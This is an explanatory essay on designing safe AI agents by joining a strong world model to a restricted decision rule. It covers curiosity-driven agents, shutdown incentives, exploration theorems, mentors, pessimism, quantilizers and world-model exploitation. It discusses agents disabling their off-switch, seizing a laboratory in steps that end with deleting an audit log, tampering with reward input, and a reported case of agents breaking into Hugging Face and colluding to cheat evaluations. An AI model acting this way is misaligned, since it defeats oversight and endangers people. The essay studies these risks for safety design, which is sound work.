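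Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Suppose an agent can either be switched off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and then choose among three others. If each of the four states is equally likely to have the highest reward, an agent that cares about the long run will stay on in three cases out of four. The theorems extend this counting to larger problems with the right symmetries. They describe optimal behaviour under most reward functions, so a builder can't use them to determine what a particular trained system will do.

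The theorems also don't fit curiosity directly, because they attach a fixed reward to each state, whereas a knowledge-seeker gains from visiting a room only if it can still learn something there. A builder could include the agent's beliefs in the state, but would then have to check whether the symmetries still hold. There is no need to count reward functions for a knowledge-seeker, though, because its reward is already known to be learning, and it learns nothing when switched off.

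Ring and Orseau reach a similar conclusion in the second half of their paper, where the environment can rewrite the agent's code. Under some conditions, the reward-seeker then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is survival. It can get its reward from the box, so the only remaining threat is losing the ability to use it. They argue that the knowledge-seeker can't be reduced to a survival machine, because staying intact isn't enough to keep it learning. It still tries to survive so that it can learn more, and the threat of death makes it somewhat more timid. They suggest that it may be the best basis for a general AI because it alone behaves as its designers intended. Their claim is about reliability, and a hospital would also need to know whether anyone should want an agent that behaves this way.

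Whether the formal agent takes the risk of being switched off into account depends on a small detail, which is whether its probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Leike and Hutter describe two possible worlds in which each action may end everything. Action α produces an observation with probability 0.1, and that observation reveals which world the agent is in. Action β produces one with probability 0.5, but it is the same in both worlds. Without rescaling, the entropy-seeker values α at 0.43 and β at 0.5, so it takes β and learns nothing. Leike and Hutter fix this by rescaling the probabilities. The agent then values α at 1 and β at 0, so it takes α, despite the 90% chance that this ends the world.

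The rescaled agent calculates as if there will always be another observation. If shutdown means that observations stop, the agent ignores the risk of it. If shutdown means an endless blank screen, every future observation has zero entropy, so the agent will try to prevent shutdown. A builder could use this difference in a formal model, but relying on it in a trained network would be rash, because the network may represent its own shutdown in either way.

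### How far the argument can be weakened

Learning about any one thing has diminishing returns. An agent learns about 2.7 bits about the coin's unknown bias from the first 100 flips, and only about 3.3 more from the next 9,900. An agent that cared only about this coin would soon have little use for a faster way to flip it. But a general knowledge-seeker moves on to another subject. For example, once it has little left to learn from the hospital's drains, it has a reason to want access to the city's drains.

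A limit on the questions is more effective. An agent can never expect to learn more than the entropy of its initial beliefs. In the maze with one unknown dispenser, there were at most 100 possible locations, so the information-seeker could gain at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, over its lifetime. Imposing such a limit by shrinking M's set of hypotheses would defeat the purpose of having a good world model. The builder can instead let M learn about everything and reward the question-choosing part only for information about a fixed list of questions.

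Suppose an agent can use the hospital's laboratory to settle one yes-or-no question per day, and each answer is worth 1 bit. It could instead spend five days gaining control of a regional laboratory and then settle four questions per day. One version of the agent has unlimited questions, and the other has ten. The table shows how many bits each plan yields.

| Days the agent looks ahead | Unlimited, hospital laboratory | Unlimited, regional laboratory | List of ten, hospital laboratory | List of ten, regional laboratory |
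|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 30 | 30 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 365 | 365 | 1,440 | 10 | 10 |

With unlimited questions, any agent that looks at least a week ahead learns more through the takeover, and the advantage keeps growing as it looks further ahead. With the list, only an agent that looks seven to nine days ahead learns more, and by at most two bits, because an agent that looks further ahead can finish the list with either laboratory. A horizon of less than a week removes the incentive with or without the list, but an agent that looks only five days ahead will never start an experiment that takes six weeks.

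If staff may switch the agent off, even an agent with the list has a small incentive to prevent it. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a shutdown each morning, before the day's tests. An agent with the list that looks at least ten days ahead expects 9.47 bits from the hospital laboratory and 9.34 from the regional one, so it has no reason to expand. But it would gain 0.53 bits by disabling the switch. The unlimited agent that looks a year ahead and takes over the regional laboratory would gain about 1,070 bits by disabling it, so the list makes the incentive about 2,000 times smaller.

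Imperfect tests also leave some uncertainty. If each test is right 99% of the time, about 0.8 bits remain after ten tests, and a maximizer with nothing else to do will keep retesting. This is the same problem as with the modest target, since an agent can always become a little more certain. The list needs a stopping rule, such as stopping once the agent has gained nine bits, and a harmless default action so that the agent doesn't then act at random. Even a tiny incentive to disable the switch needs a separate restraint, because disabling it may take a capable agent almost no effort.

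Researchers have already used information-seeking as one component of larger agents, with something other than curiosity setting the limits. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp agent normally pursues reward but starts a burst of exploration whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold. The threshold falls towards zero over time, so the agent never stops exploring permanently, although Leike and Hutter note that the share of its steps spent exploring also shrinks towards zero. A builder who wanted milder curiosity could keep the threshold fixed. At 0.01 bits, an agent that looked one flip ahead would stop investigating the unknown coin after about 70 flips. The agent would lose the guarantee of eventually finding the best policy, however, and would still maximize information gain during each burst. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* also draws on the 2013 knowledge-seeker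 to design a general agent meant to end up with no ambitions beyond its task.

### Would a curious AI keep people around?

When Elon Musk introduced his company xAI in July 2023, he argued that the safest AI would be a maximally curious one that tries to understand the universe, because it would find a world with humanity more interesting than one without. In an interview with the entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath in late 2025, he said an AI should value truth and beauty as well as curiosity. He still expected that a curious AI would rather watch humanity continue than exterminate it.

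This argument has some merit. People and their societies are hard to predict, and if humanity went extinct, nobody could find out what it would have done next. An information-seeker with a long horizon therefore has a reason not to destroy a source it hasn't finished studying, much as it has a reason to avoid traps.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in July 2023 in *Contra the xAI Alignment Plan*. He agreed that people are more interesting than rocks but denied that a free and flourishing civilization must be the most interesting use of the available matter. He observed that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies seldom benefits the flies.

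The formulas support him. An information-seeker compares what it would learn from people with what it could learn by using the same land, energy and computers for something else. It may also need far fewer people than there are. If it wants to know how common some trait is and has already examined 10,000 people, it would learn less than 0.0001 bits from examining one more. It would have many other questions, because people differ in countless ways, but it could answer each from a sample or from stored records. Its goal also gives no weight to whether the people it learns from are well. It might prefer to start an outbreak in a hospital ward, because it would learn much more from that than from a ward where nothing happens.

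Musk's word "interesting" hides much of this, because what people find interesting reflects what they care about, while entropy and information gain do not. Adding truth and beauty brings some human values back in, but then the plan's safety depends on those values and how the builder defines them, and curiosity contributes little to it.

Alexander's other objection applies to any plan that starts by choosing a goal. He thinks the unsolved problem is getting an AI to pursue a chosen goal at all. Someone who could do that would be wiser to build an AI that follows people's instructions, which they can later change, than one permanently committed to a single aim such as curiosity.

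## Running experiments: when learning requires acting

An agent can read a hospital's records without changing anything there, but it can't answer every question that way. Bachman and colleagues, whose networks chose which pixels to look at, wanted information-seeking agents to ask "what would happen if...?" as well as "what's happening?" To answer a "what would happen if...?" question, someone usually has to act and watch the result. An experiment therefore changes both the world and what the agent knows about it, which control theorists call a dual effect. M can estimate how much an experiment would teach the agent, but D has to consider all of the experiment's other effects.

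### Two ways to test a drainpipe

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, used Claude Shannon's information theory to score experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge, not to reach a decision. The score is the uncertainty before the experiment minus the average uncertainty after it:

H(θ) − Σ_y P(y) H(θ | y).

Here θ is the unknown fact, y is a possible result, and H is entropy in bits. The formula is the knowledge-seeker's expected information gain, applied to a single experiment. Statisticians now use Lindley's measure widely, including to find optimal designs (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010, *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*).

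Suppose M thinks it equally likely that the bacterium causing the infections on ward 4 lives in the shared drainpipe or arrives with the food. M's initial uncertainty is 1 bit. Test A, a harmless swab of the pipe, gives the right answer 80% of the time whichever explanation is true. After one swab, M is 80% sure of one explanation, which leaves −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.72 bits of uncertainty. The expected information gain is therefore 0.28 bits.

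Test B forces a tracer through the pipe under pressure and is right 99% of the time. It leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty, so the expected gain is 0.92 bits. But it has a 1% chance of bursting the pipe and spraying the bacterium over patients, some of whom would die.

An information maximizer that may run one test picks B, because Lindley's formula has no term for the burst pipe. According to Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, statisticians who choose experiments by maximizing information usually set experimental costs aside, and they disagree about which measures of information are valid. A different measure would not help here, because anyone who has B's result can imitate A's by reversing it about 19% of the time, so any reasonable measure must rank B at least as high as A. The builder has to account for the burst pipe some other way.

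### When a gentler test is good enough

The hospital could swab the pipe more than once. If the errors are independent, a majority vote of 13 swabs is wrong only 0.7% of the time. Together the swabs provide about 0.97 bits, more than test B, without endangering anyone.

An agent can save work by stopping early. Each swab multiplies the odds of the explanation it supports by four, so when one explanation is ahead by four swabs, its odds are 256 to 1. An agent that stops at that point is wrong about 0.4% of the time and needs 6.6 swabs on average. This is a mild way to experiment, because the agent decides in advance how accurate it needs to be and stops when it gets there. A maximizer that gave no weight to a burst pipe would run test B even after 13 swabs, to remove some of the 0.03 bits of uncertainty that remain on average.

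An accuracy target has the same weakness as any satisficing threshold, since test B and the 13 swabs both meet a target of 99%. D therefore needs to reject plans that are too dangerous before checking whether the rest are accurate enough.

Swabs can replace the pressure test only if their errors are independent, or nearly so. If the bacteria sit too deep in the pipe for any swab to reach, every swab will give the same wrong result. If a shared fault like this makes every swab wrong in 5% of cases, taking more swabs can't bring the error rate below 5%.

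The gentle test also has to be harmless. If each swab had even a 0.1% chance of causing the same damage, 13 swabs would have a 1.3% chance of causing it, which is higher than the risk from one pressure test. There has to be enough time as well, because at one swab a day, the early-stopping rule takes 5.6 days longer than the pressure test on average. Ignoring the small difference in accuracy, the delay would justify the pressure test only if each extra day did more than about 1/560 as much harm as a burst pipe.

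Sometimes no substitute exists because the question is about the dangerous act itself. Swabbing the old pipe can't show whether it will withstand the pressure. Engineers could test a similar pipe elsewhere, but they would have to assume that the two pipes behave alike.

### The agent that tries everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that a strong enough commitment to learning by trial leads to disaster. The theorem applies to reward-seeking agents that are strongly asymptotically optimal, meaning that their choices eventually become as good as any still open to them. Much research on reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming an ergodic world, where an agent can get from any state to any other and so recover from any mistake. That assumption fails in a hospital, where a mistake can kill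 a patient.

The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The agent's guarantee covers every environment that a computer could simulate, so the agent can't rule any of them out in advance.
- Rewards range from 0 to 1, and nothing the agent can do in the real world brings almost the maximum reward almost all the time, forever. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven assumption.
- The event in question stays accessible. This means that a recognizable situation keeps recurring in which some fixed procedure would cause the event with at least some minimum probability.

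Under these assumptions, the event will happen with probability 1. The title refers to the agent's own destruction, but the theorem applies equally to a burst pipe. The proof has roughly these steps:

1. Suppose the agent runs the pressure test three times and never again, although it keeps getting opportunities.
2. Imagine another world that is exactly like the real one until the fourth pressure test, after which every reward is the maximum forever. A computer could simulate this world, so the agent's guarantee covers it.
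3. Since the agent never runs the fourth test, it sees the same things in both worlds and does the same things. In the imaginary world, it passes up perfect rewards forever.
4. An asymptotically optimal agent can't do that, so it must run the test a fourth time. The same argument applies to the fifth test and every later one.
5. If each test has at least a 1% chance of bursting the pipe, the chance that the pipe survives is at most 37% after 100 tests and 0.004% after 1,000.

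One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He sensibly never tried, so he could never rule out that he was missing something wonderful. An asymptotically optimal agent has to resolve this kind of uncertainty about what it might be missing.

A slightly weaker theorem covers agents that are optimal only on average over time. Together, the two theorems apply to Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, the three main agents with proven guarantees of this kind. All three try everything even if the No Heaven assumption is false.

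The theorem gives no time limit, so an agent might take so long to return to a dangerous act that nobody would need to worry. It also doesn't distinguish good ways of making an event inaccessible from bad ones. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer destroy itself, and they compare this to a mental hospital taking away its patients' pens. But locking the valve that test B needs would keep the pipe safe, and the agent may still be able to do everything useful.

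The theorem also doesn't apply to every agent that learns. AIXI may stop exploring, and Cohen and colleagues illustrate why with an agent that has two actions. One always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 at every step after that, but there is a 50% chance that it will never give a reward. The agent values each step's reward at 90% of the same reward one step earlier. Trying the uncertain action once at the start is worth about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. After a failed attempt at step 100, another attempt is worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying. It may miss a lot of reward, but Cohen and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable given their theorem. The theorem doesn't apply to pure knowledge-seekers either, since they don't seek reward.

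So a builder who follows the proposal can't promise that an agent will both be safe and eventually discover the best action in every possible world through its own trials. Some questions about untried actions will have to stay unanswered, or someone else will have to answer them.

### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues propose their own remedy, an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. The mentor could be a person or an existing system that people trust, and doesn't need to be an expert. At each step, Mentee either takes the action with the highest expected reward or asks the mentor to choose the action.

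Mentee asks more often when it expects to learn more from watching. It considers demonstrations of every length m, because some facts emerge only after many steps. For each length, it estimates how much information, G, a demonstration would provide about the world and the mentor's habits. The chance of asking is a weighted average of terms of the form min(1, ηG/m), where η is a constant the builder sets.

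This design has two guarantees, as long as Mentee's initial hypotheses include the true world and the mentor's actual way of acting, and Mentee's horizon stays bounded. The probability of asking falls to zero, because Mentee starts with finite uncertainty and can't gain information forever. Mentee's performance also eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, because once Mentee can accurately predict what the mentor would achieve, it will notice if its own plan is worse and change it.

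Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee with the software that Aslanides wrote for knowledge-seekers, in a 10 × 10 maze where an agent that fell into a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the mentor and more than Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee asked for help in about 7% of its steps. The maze is a favourable test for Mentee because the mentor knew where every trap was.

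A mentor who acts may offer better protection than a supervisor who only vetoes. Cohen and colleagues observe that some dangerous sequences of actions are so complicated and unfamiliar that a person would never carry them out, yet the same person might not recognize the danger when a machine proposes them. But if the supervisor can recognize the danger, Cohen and colleagues prefer the veto because it interferes less with an otherwise successful agent.

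Mentee could still run the pressure test. When it isn't asking for help, it maximizes expected reward, and the example with two actions shows that such an agent will experiment whenever it expects the benefit to outweigh the loss. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee could also destroy itself by generalizing badly from what it has seen. Their claim that its exploration is safe covers only the steps the mentor chooses.

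### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, also restrain the agent's choice of actions. Their agent ranks its models of the world by probability and selects them in order, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a fraction β. It then picks the plan with the best worst-case expected reward across those models.

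Suppose a model with probability 0.90 implies that the pressure test is harmless and worth 0.9, while a model with probability 0.07 implies that the pipe will certainly burst, making the test worth 0. Swabbing the pipe is worth 0.7 in every model. An agent that maximizes expected reward runs the pressure test, which is worth at least 0.90 × 0.9 = 0.81. A pessimist with β = 0.95 keeps both models, values the pressure test at 0, and swabs the pipe. With β = 0.85, it would keep only the first model and run the pressure test.

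This kind of pessimism guards against risks the agent is unsure about, but not against risks it has already measured. If the pressure test had a 1% chance of bursting the pipe in every model, the test would be worth 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.89 in the worst model, and even an extremely pessimistic agent would run it. The builder still has to decide how much known risk to patients the agent may accept, and either include a penalty for it in the rewards or set a limit.

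A pessimist rarely tries anything new, so this agent also has a mentor. The agent asks for help when the mentor might plausibly do much better than the agent's own plan would in the worst case, or when all its plans have a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its requests for help become vanishingly rare.

Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event E that the agent's models are able to detect, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time without the mentor is at least

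1 − (1 − β)/(c_E w).

Here w is the initial probability of the true model, and c_E relates it to the initial probability of a model that matches the true one until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until E happens, no evidence can count against this second model. If β is high enough, the agent keeps it on its list, so every plan that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. An agent that prepares for this possibility leaves new things to its mentor. The exploration theorem instead uses a world where one more try brings perfect rewards forever, and an agent that must do well in that world tries everything.

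The builder doesn't have to define the catastrophe or even think of it, which is a big advantage, but the guarantee requires extreme pessimism. Suppose w is 1% and c_E is 1/1,000. With β = 0.95, the bound is far below zero, so it guarantees nothing. To be 99% sure that the agent won't cause E, the builder needs β = 0.9999999. Letting the mentor act for a long time first would reduce the pessimism needed. If that raised w to 50%, β = 0.999995 would be enough.

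Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a pessimist could still outperform people. They ask how often people fail to exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real given the evidence those people have seen, and hesitantly answer "very often". Their argument is plausible for a 99% pessimist, but by the numbers above the agent would have to be much more pessimistic, and it might then ignore most of those patterns. The theorem also applies equally to unprecedented disasters and unprecedented cures. Nobody can run the full agent, because the calculations are manageable only when the set of models is very simple.

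### Rules for mild experimentation

A builder who can't run an ideal pessimist can still restrict which experiments D may choose. The table compares five such rules by the discoveries lost under each.

| Rule | Discoveries it gives up | Danger that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Use existing data only | Effects of actions that nobody has tried, and causes that the records can't separate | M may be confidently wrong about what an action would do |
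| People run every test | Findings that need thousands of quick trials, each based on the last | Staff may carry out a harmful test without recognizing it |
| Choose from an approved list | Findings that need a new kind of test | Approved steps may be dangerous in combination |
| Simulate first | Effects that the simulator leaves out, if the agent rejects every plan that looks useless in simulation | A plan may be safe only in the simulator |
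| Cap cost and irreversible damage | Effects that appear only at large scale, after a long time, or through lasting change | The cap depends on M's own estimate of the damage |

The gentlest rule is to use only existing data, but this can give the wrong answer however much data M has. Suppose a new disinfectant halves the rate of infection, from 20% to 10% of patients on dirty wards and from 4% to 2% on clean ones. A hospital with 100 wards of each kind, all the same size, uses it on 90 dirty wards and 10 clean ones. The infection rate is then 9.2% with the disinfectant and 5.6% without it, so the disinfectant appears to cause infections. M can correct for this if the records show which wards were dirty. If they don't, more records from the same hospital won't help. Assigning the disinfectant at random to half the wards of each kind would show its real effect, with infection rates of 6% with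 it and 12% without it. But that is an experiment, and it would leave some patients without the better disinfectant.

An approved list works well when the steps don't affect one another. When they do, steps that are safe alone can be dangerous together. Mixing two approved cleaning products, for example, can release a poisonous gas. With 50 approved steps, an agent can form 125,000 sequences of three, and no committee will have reviewed them all. The hospital may therefore prefer to approve complete procedures, even though the agent can then do much less.

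M can discard bad plans with little effort by simulating them. But a simulator built from M's own beliefs can only show what those beliefs imply. If M wrongly believes that the pipe is made of steel, the pipe will survive every simulated pressure test. A simulator that engineers built separately is more useful because its mistakes are less likely to match M's.

Caps on damage should apply to all experiments combined as well as to each one, because small risks add up, as they do with Scientist AI's guardrail. Cohen and colleagues list one approach to safe exploration that allows only actions that probably let the agent return to its current state. This would stop the agent from breaking the pipe, but also from learning anything that only a permanent change can reveal. It also relies on M to predict what is reversible, and M's predictions are weakest for the unfamiliar actions that an experiment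 is meant to explore.

Combining the rules avoids some of these losses. The agent could look for an answer in the records, use simulation to rule out the worst plans, and run approved tests within the caps until it is sure enough. People would decide whether to run anything more dangerous. They may reasonably decide to run the pressure test, for example after moving the patients to another ward, which removes most of the danger and leaves the test just as informative. A good world model makes such precautions much easier to find.

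### How laboratories divide the work

Automated laboratories already use combinations like this, mostly for practical reasons. The descriptions below come from news reports, which cover how people supervised the systems in more detail than how the software chose its experiments.

PoLARIS, a system from North Carolina State University and Brown University, ran 120 experiments in 12 hours to make lead-free nanomaterials brighter. Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف* reports that scientists chose the starting materials and the property to improve. The algorithm then varied the proportions, temperature and reaction time within the range they had set. Pushing brightness upwards isn't mild, but the algorithm could act only inside tiny droplets of chemicals, and the limits on its actions kept it safe whatever its decision rule.

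A system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden had more influence over the research questions. It searched about 60,000 recorded relationships in yeast biology for logical rules and produced 1,933 hypotheses, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments*. A language model then designed experiments that suited the laboratory's equipment. Researchers chose which hypotheses to test, set the boundaries of the research, and did some of the physical work. The experiments uncovered several little-studied interactions, including one in which a substance partly protects yeast from formic acid. The Chalmers team used explicit logic to generate the hypotheses because language models can make unsupported claims. This method also suits the proposal, because people can read the rules behind a hypothesis before any robot acts on it.

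AutoLabs, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, leaves the choice of experiment to people and translates their goals into instructions for a laboratory robot. R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop* lists the system's safeguards, which include repeated error checks, questions to the user about unclear details, tests against the hardware's limits, and human review before the robot starts. The developers tried 20 versions of the system on five experiments, two of which the physical robot fully carried out. Letting the system consult earlier, validated procedures improved nearly all the results in one version but made them worse in another, so even a plausible safeguard needs testing.

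Laboratories may not keep this division for long. R&D World's *A new roadmap for automation in synthetic biology* describes a plan for laboratories that design, build and test new organisms with little human involvement. Under the plan, a laboratory can automate its methods, analysis and hypotheses separately, each partly or completely. It could therefore automate its methods completely while people still choose the hypotheses. The case for keeping people involved is stronger for these laboratories than for PoLARIS, because an escaped organism, unlike a droplet, can reproduce.

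Research agents that work on computers have no physical equipment to limit them, and their experiments can reach other people's systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, the research non-profit METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which found that the agents seemed to have broken in mainly to learn how they were being scored, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*.

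Cohen and Hutter described a similar incentive in 2020. An agent that wants reward may be unsure whether the reward depends on how satisfied its operators are or only on the number they type in. The answer determines its best strategy, so it has a reason to experiment with taking control of the keyboard. They suggest that a pessimistic agent would not try this, because it would judge the experiment by the model in which the operators' satisfaction matters, but they say this argument needs more rigour. Until someone makes the argument rigorous, a hospital would be wise to leave the agent's scoring system off the list of things the agent may investigate and to block its access to that system.

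## Joining a strong world model to a restricted decision rule

Blocking the agent's access to its scoring system removes one danger the builder has foreseen. The decision rule also has to protect against unforeseen dangers, even as M improves. Researchers have proposed several ways to join a strong world model to a restricted decision rule. They differ mainly in what happens when M is wrong and in how easily an agent can get around the restriction.

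### Picking at random from the best tenth

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2015. It needs a base distribution, γ, which is a set of actions with probabilities that people already trust. For the hospital, γ could contain the plans its staff might propose, weighted by how often they would propose them. M estimates how well each plan would do at the task, and D ranks the plans by those estimates. D then keeps the top-ranked plans whose probabilities add up to q and picks one of them at random, in proportion to their original probabilities. Taylor and colleagues regard finding a suitable γ as the main difficulty. This example assumes the hospital has one.

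The safety guarantee has a short proof. Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer picks plan a. For a discarded plan, Q(a) is zero. The plans that remain have a total probability of q, so D divides each one's probability by q to make the total 1. No plan therefore becomes more than 1/q times likelier than it was, or Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that this also holds for a plan on the boundary, which keeps only part of its probability. Now let c(a) be the harm that plan a would do. Nobody needs to know c(a), but it can't be negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all plans gives

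Σ_a Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ_a γ(a) c(a).

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm of picking an action directly from γ. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of Taylor's work, gives this factor as 10 for q = 0.1 and 100 for q = 0.01.

Suppose the staff are equally likely to propose any of 1,000 plans. One plan rewrites the laboratory's reporting software so that the register shows no infections, which does 1,000 units of harm. The others do no harm. The table shows what happens if M correctly predicts that the harmful plan would produce the lowest count.

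| How the agent chooses | Chance of the software plan | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| At random from γ | 0.1% | 1 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1% | 10 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 10% | 100 |
| Maximizer | 100% | 1,000 |

The inequality does not contain M, which only determines which plans count as the best tenth. If a weak M ranks the software plan near the bottom, neither the quantilizer nor the maximizer does any harm. If a better M ranks it first, expected harm rises from 0 to 10 for the quantilizer and from 0 to 1,000 for the maximizer. The quantilizer's expected harm then stays at 10 even if M becomes perfect or an intruder tampers with its estimates. This independence from M is the strongest formal support for the proposal, because a builder can improve M without limit and still know how much worse than γ the agent's choices could be.

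Taylor also proved that no other rule does better under the same guarantee. Suppose a rule makes some plan 50 times as likely as γ does. Since nobody knows which plans are harmful, all the harm might come from that one, and the expected harm would then be 50 times as high. To guarantee a factor of at most 10, a rule must never make any plan more than 10 times as likely as γ does. The quantilizer does best within that limit because it applies the full factor of 10 to the plans that M ranks highest.

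The proof fails if c(a) can be negative, which happens when the task leaves out something good. For example, letting relatives visit may slightly raise infections while helping patients in ways the infection count ignores, so a quantilizer will tend to discard plans that allow visits. Carey shows that if the omitted benefits can be large but the omitted harms are limited, either copying people or maximizing the stated goal has a better guarantee than quantilizing. If neither is limited, only copying people has any guarantee.

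Taylor and colleagues suggested testing mild agents in video games with glitches that a player could exploit. Carey did something similar with three simulated tasks: driving a car out of a valley, making a robot hop, and playing pinball. In the pinball game, a player can trap the ball between two bumpers and score indefinitely, which Carey treated as unwanted. The quantilizers learned from the best human demonstrations, as ranked by a flawed score. In all three tasks, they earned higher true scores than agents trained to maximize the flawed score.

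A quantilizer with q = 0.01 was clearly better at hopping than simple imitation of people, but the quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation at the other two tasks, including pinball, the only one the theorem's guarantee covered. Carey's networks learned only from samples of human play and could only approximate a quantilizer, so they could lose some of that guarantee.

### How five small steps add up

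The factor of 1/q applies to a single choice, so it can compound over a sequence of choices. Suppose an agent could take control of the laboratory in five steps, from requesting a password to deleting the audit log, and that a member of staff who had taken the earlier steps would take the next one with probability 0.01. Staff would then complete the sequence once in 10 billion attempts. An agent that quantilizes each step separately at q = 0.1 can make every step ten times more likely, so it may complete the sequence once in 100,000 attempts, which is 100,000 times as often as staff would.

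This happens only when the harm depends on the combination of choices. If the five choices don't interact, their expected harms add up, and the total is still at most 10 times that of γ. But a builder often can't tell in advance which choices will interact. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

A builder can restore the factor of 10 by having D choose all five steps at once, as a single plan, which limits the probability of the takeover to at most one in a billion. But with 100 options at each step there are 10 billion plans, and each has to specify in advance how the agent will respond to surprises. The builder could instead have D choose each step separately, with q set so that the total factor stays at 10. That requires a q of about 0.63 for each of five choices, or about 0.994 for each of 365 daily choices. An agent that discards only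 the worst 0.6% of its options each day is very safe relative to γ, but it will hardly do better than the staff.

### A tiny controller inside a large model

Another approach is to make D too small to represent clever strategies. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built an agent for a version of the video game Doom in which monsters shoot fireballs across a room at the player. Two networks, with 6.1 million adjustable numbers in total, learned to compress the screen images and predict what would happen next. The controller that chose the player's moves had only 1,088 adjustable numbers. The score was the number of time steps the player survived, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counted as solving the task.

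The networks learned from 10,000 games played at random. Ha and Schmidhuber then trained the controller entirely inside the networks' imitation of the game. A setting called temperature determined how random the imitation was. At a temperature of 0.1, the simulated monsters never fired. Controllers trained at that temperature usually got the perfect score of 2,100 in the imitation, but in the real game they did worse than a player moving at random. In other early experiments, the controller learned to move in ways that made simulated fireballs vanish as they formed.

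Raising the temperature made the imitation harder than the real game and its flaws harder to exploit. The final controller survived about 900 steps in the imitation and about 1,100 in the real game. A good score in the model can therefore greatly overstate or understate how well a controller will do in the real game, depending on how easy the model is to exploit.

The controller was small but not mild, because its 1,088 numbers came from a search that kept adjusting them to maximize the imagined score. The controller could also read the prediction network's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. A builder who wants restraint has to limit both D and the search that produces it.

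Researchers still regard this as a serious problem. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the Doom case, describes the agent as optimizing against the quirks of a neural network. *RENEW* (2026) calls such exploitation the central vulnerability of training agents in learned models and repairs the models using preferences. A survey, also called *World Models* (2026), warns that small errors accumulate over many imagined steps even when each prediction looks accurate.

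*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that the problem is nearly unavoidable. A model is exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that scores higher in reality. Suppose D can adjust the probability of each action by any small amount. If the model's ranking of policies is even slightly wrong, then some small adjustment to some policy raises the score in the model and lowers it in reality, which makes the model exploitable. The only exceptions are trivial cases in which all policies score the same. The result still holds when D considers only nearly optimal policies. The theorem covers worlds with a finite number of states and doesn't imply that the reversals are large.

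*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) provides some of the clearest evidence for stopping early. It studies planners that improve a plan over many rounds of search in a learned model. On some problems, the plan from an earlier round would have worked, but the planner kept searching and ended with one that failed. In one comparison, the final plan failed on between 7% and 52% of the problems that some round had solved. The planners could not keep the working plan because the learned models could not distinguish it from the bad ones.

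A quantilizer is partly protected against M's mistakes, because its bound applies to harm from them as well as from a badly stated goal. If few plans in γ rely on a flaw in M, the quantilizer will rarely pick one that does. Carey notes that another group independently arrived at quantilization in 2017 as a way to plan with a learned model, but didn't analyse in much detail why it worked.

### Aiming for a target and not above it

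Jobst Heitzig and colleagues design agents that aim to bring some quantity to a target value, or into a target range, with no reason to exceed it. A satisficer accepts anything above its threshold, including the maximum, whereas these agents would treat the maximum as missing the target. Their designs closely match the proposal, since the world model M learns but the decision rule D is fixed code that training cannot change.

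Suppose the hospital wants to prevent six infections this quarter, on average. Hand-washing reminders would prevent four and earlier catheter removal would prevent eight, so the agent can toss a coin between them. But it could also average six by barring all frail patients, which would prevent 20, with probability 0.3 and doing nothing otherwise. A target for the average does not rule out extreme actions, so D needs further rules, such as preferring actions whose own results lie close to the target. A maximizer usually has only one best policy, but many policies can reach a target, so an agent with a target can use these rules to choose a safer one.

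Over several months, the agent adjusts its target as events unfold. After choosing an action, it calculates the lowest and highest averages it could still reach. Suppose these are 2 and 12, so a target of 6 lies 40% of the way up. If next month goes well, the range becomes 4 to 16, and if it goes badly, 0 to 8. The agent again aims 40% of the way up, which gives a target of 8.8 after a good month and 3.2 after a bad one. If both are equally likely, the average is still 6. A benefit of this rule is that the agent doesn't try harder after bad luck, whereas an agent with a fixed quota would have the most reason to choose drastic plans when it was falling behind.

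If M's predictions are correct and the target is within reach, the agent hits its target on average. This guarantee is weaker than the quantilizer's, which holds however wrong M is. But an agent that doesn't look for the highest estimate has less reason to seek out M's mistakes.

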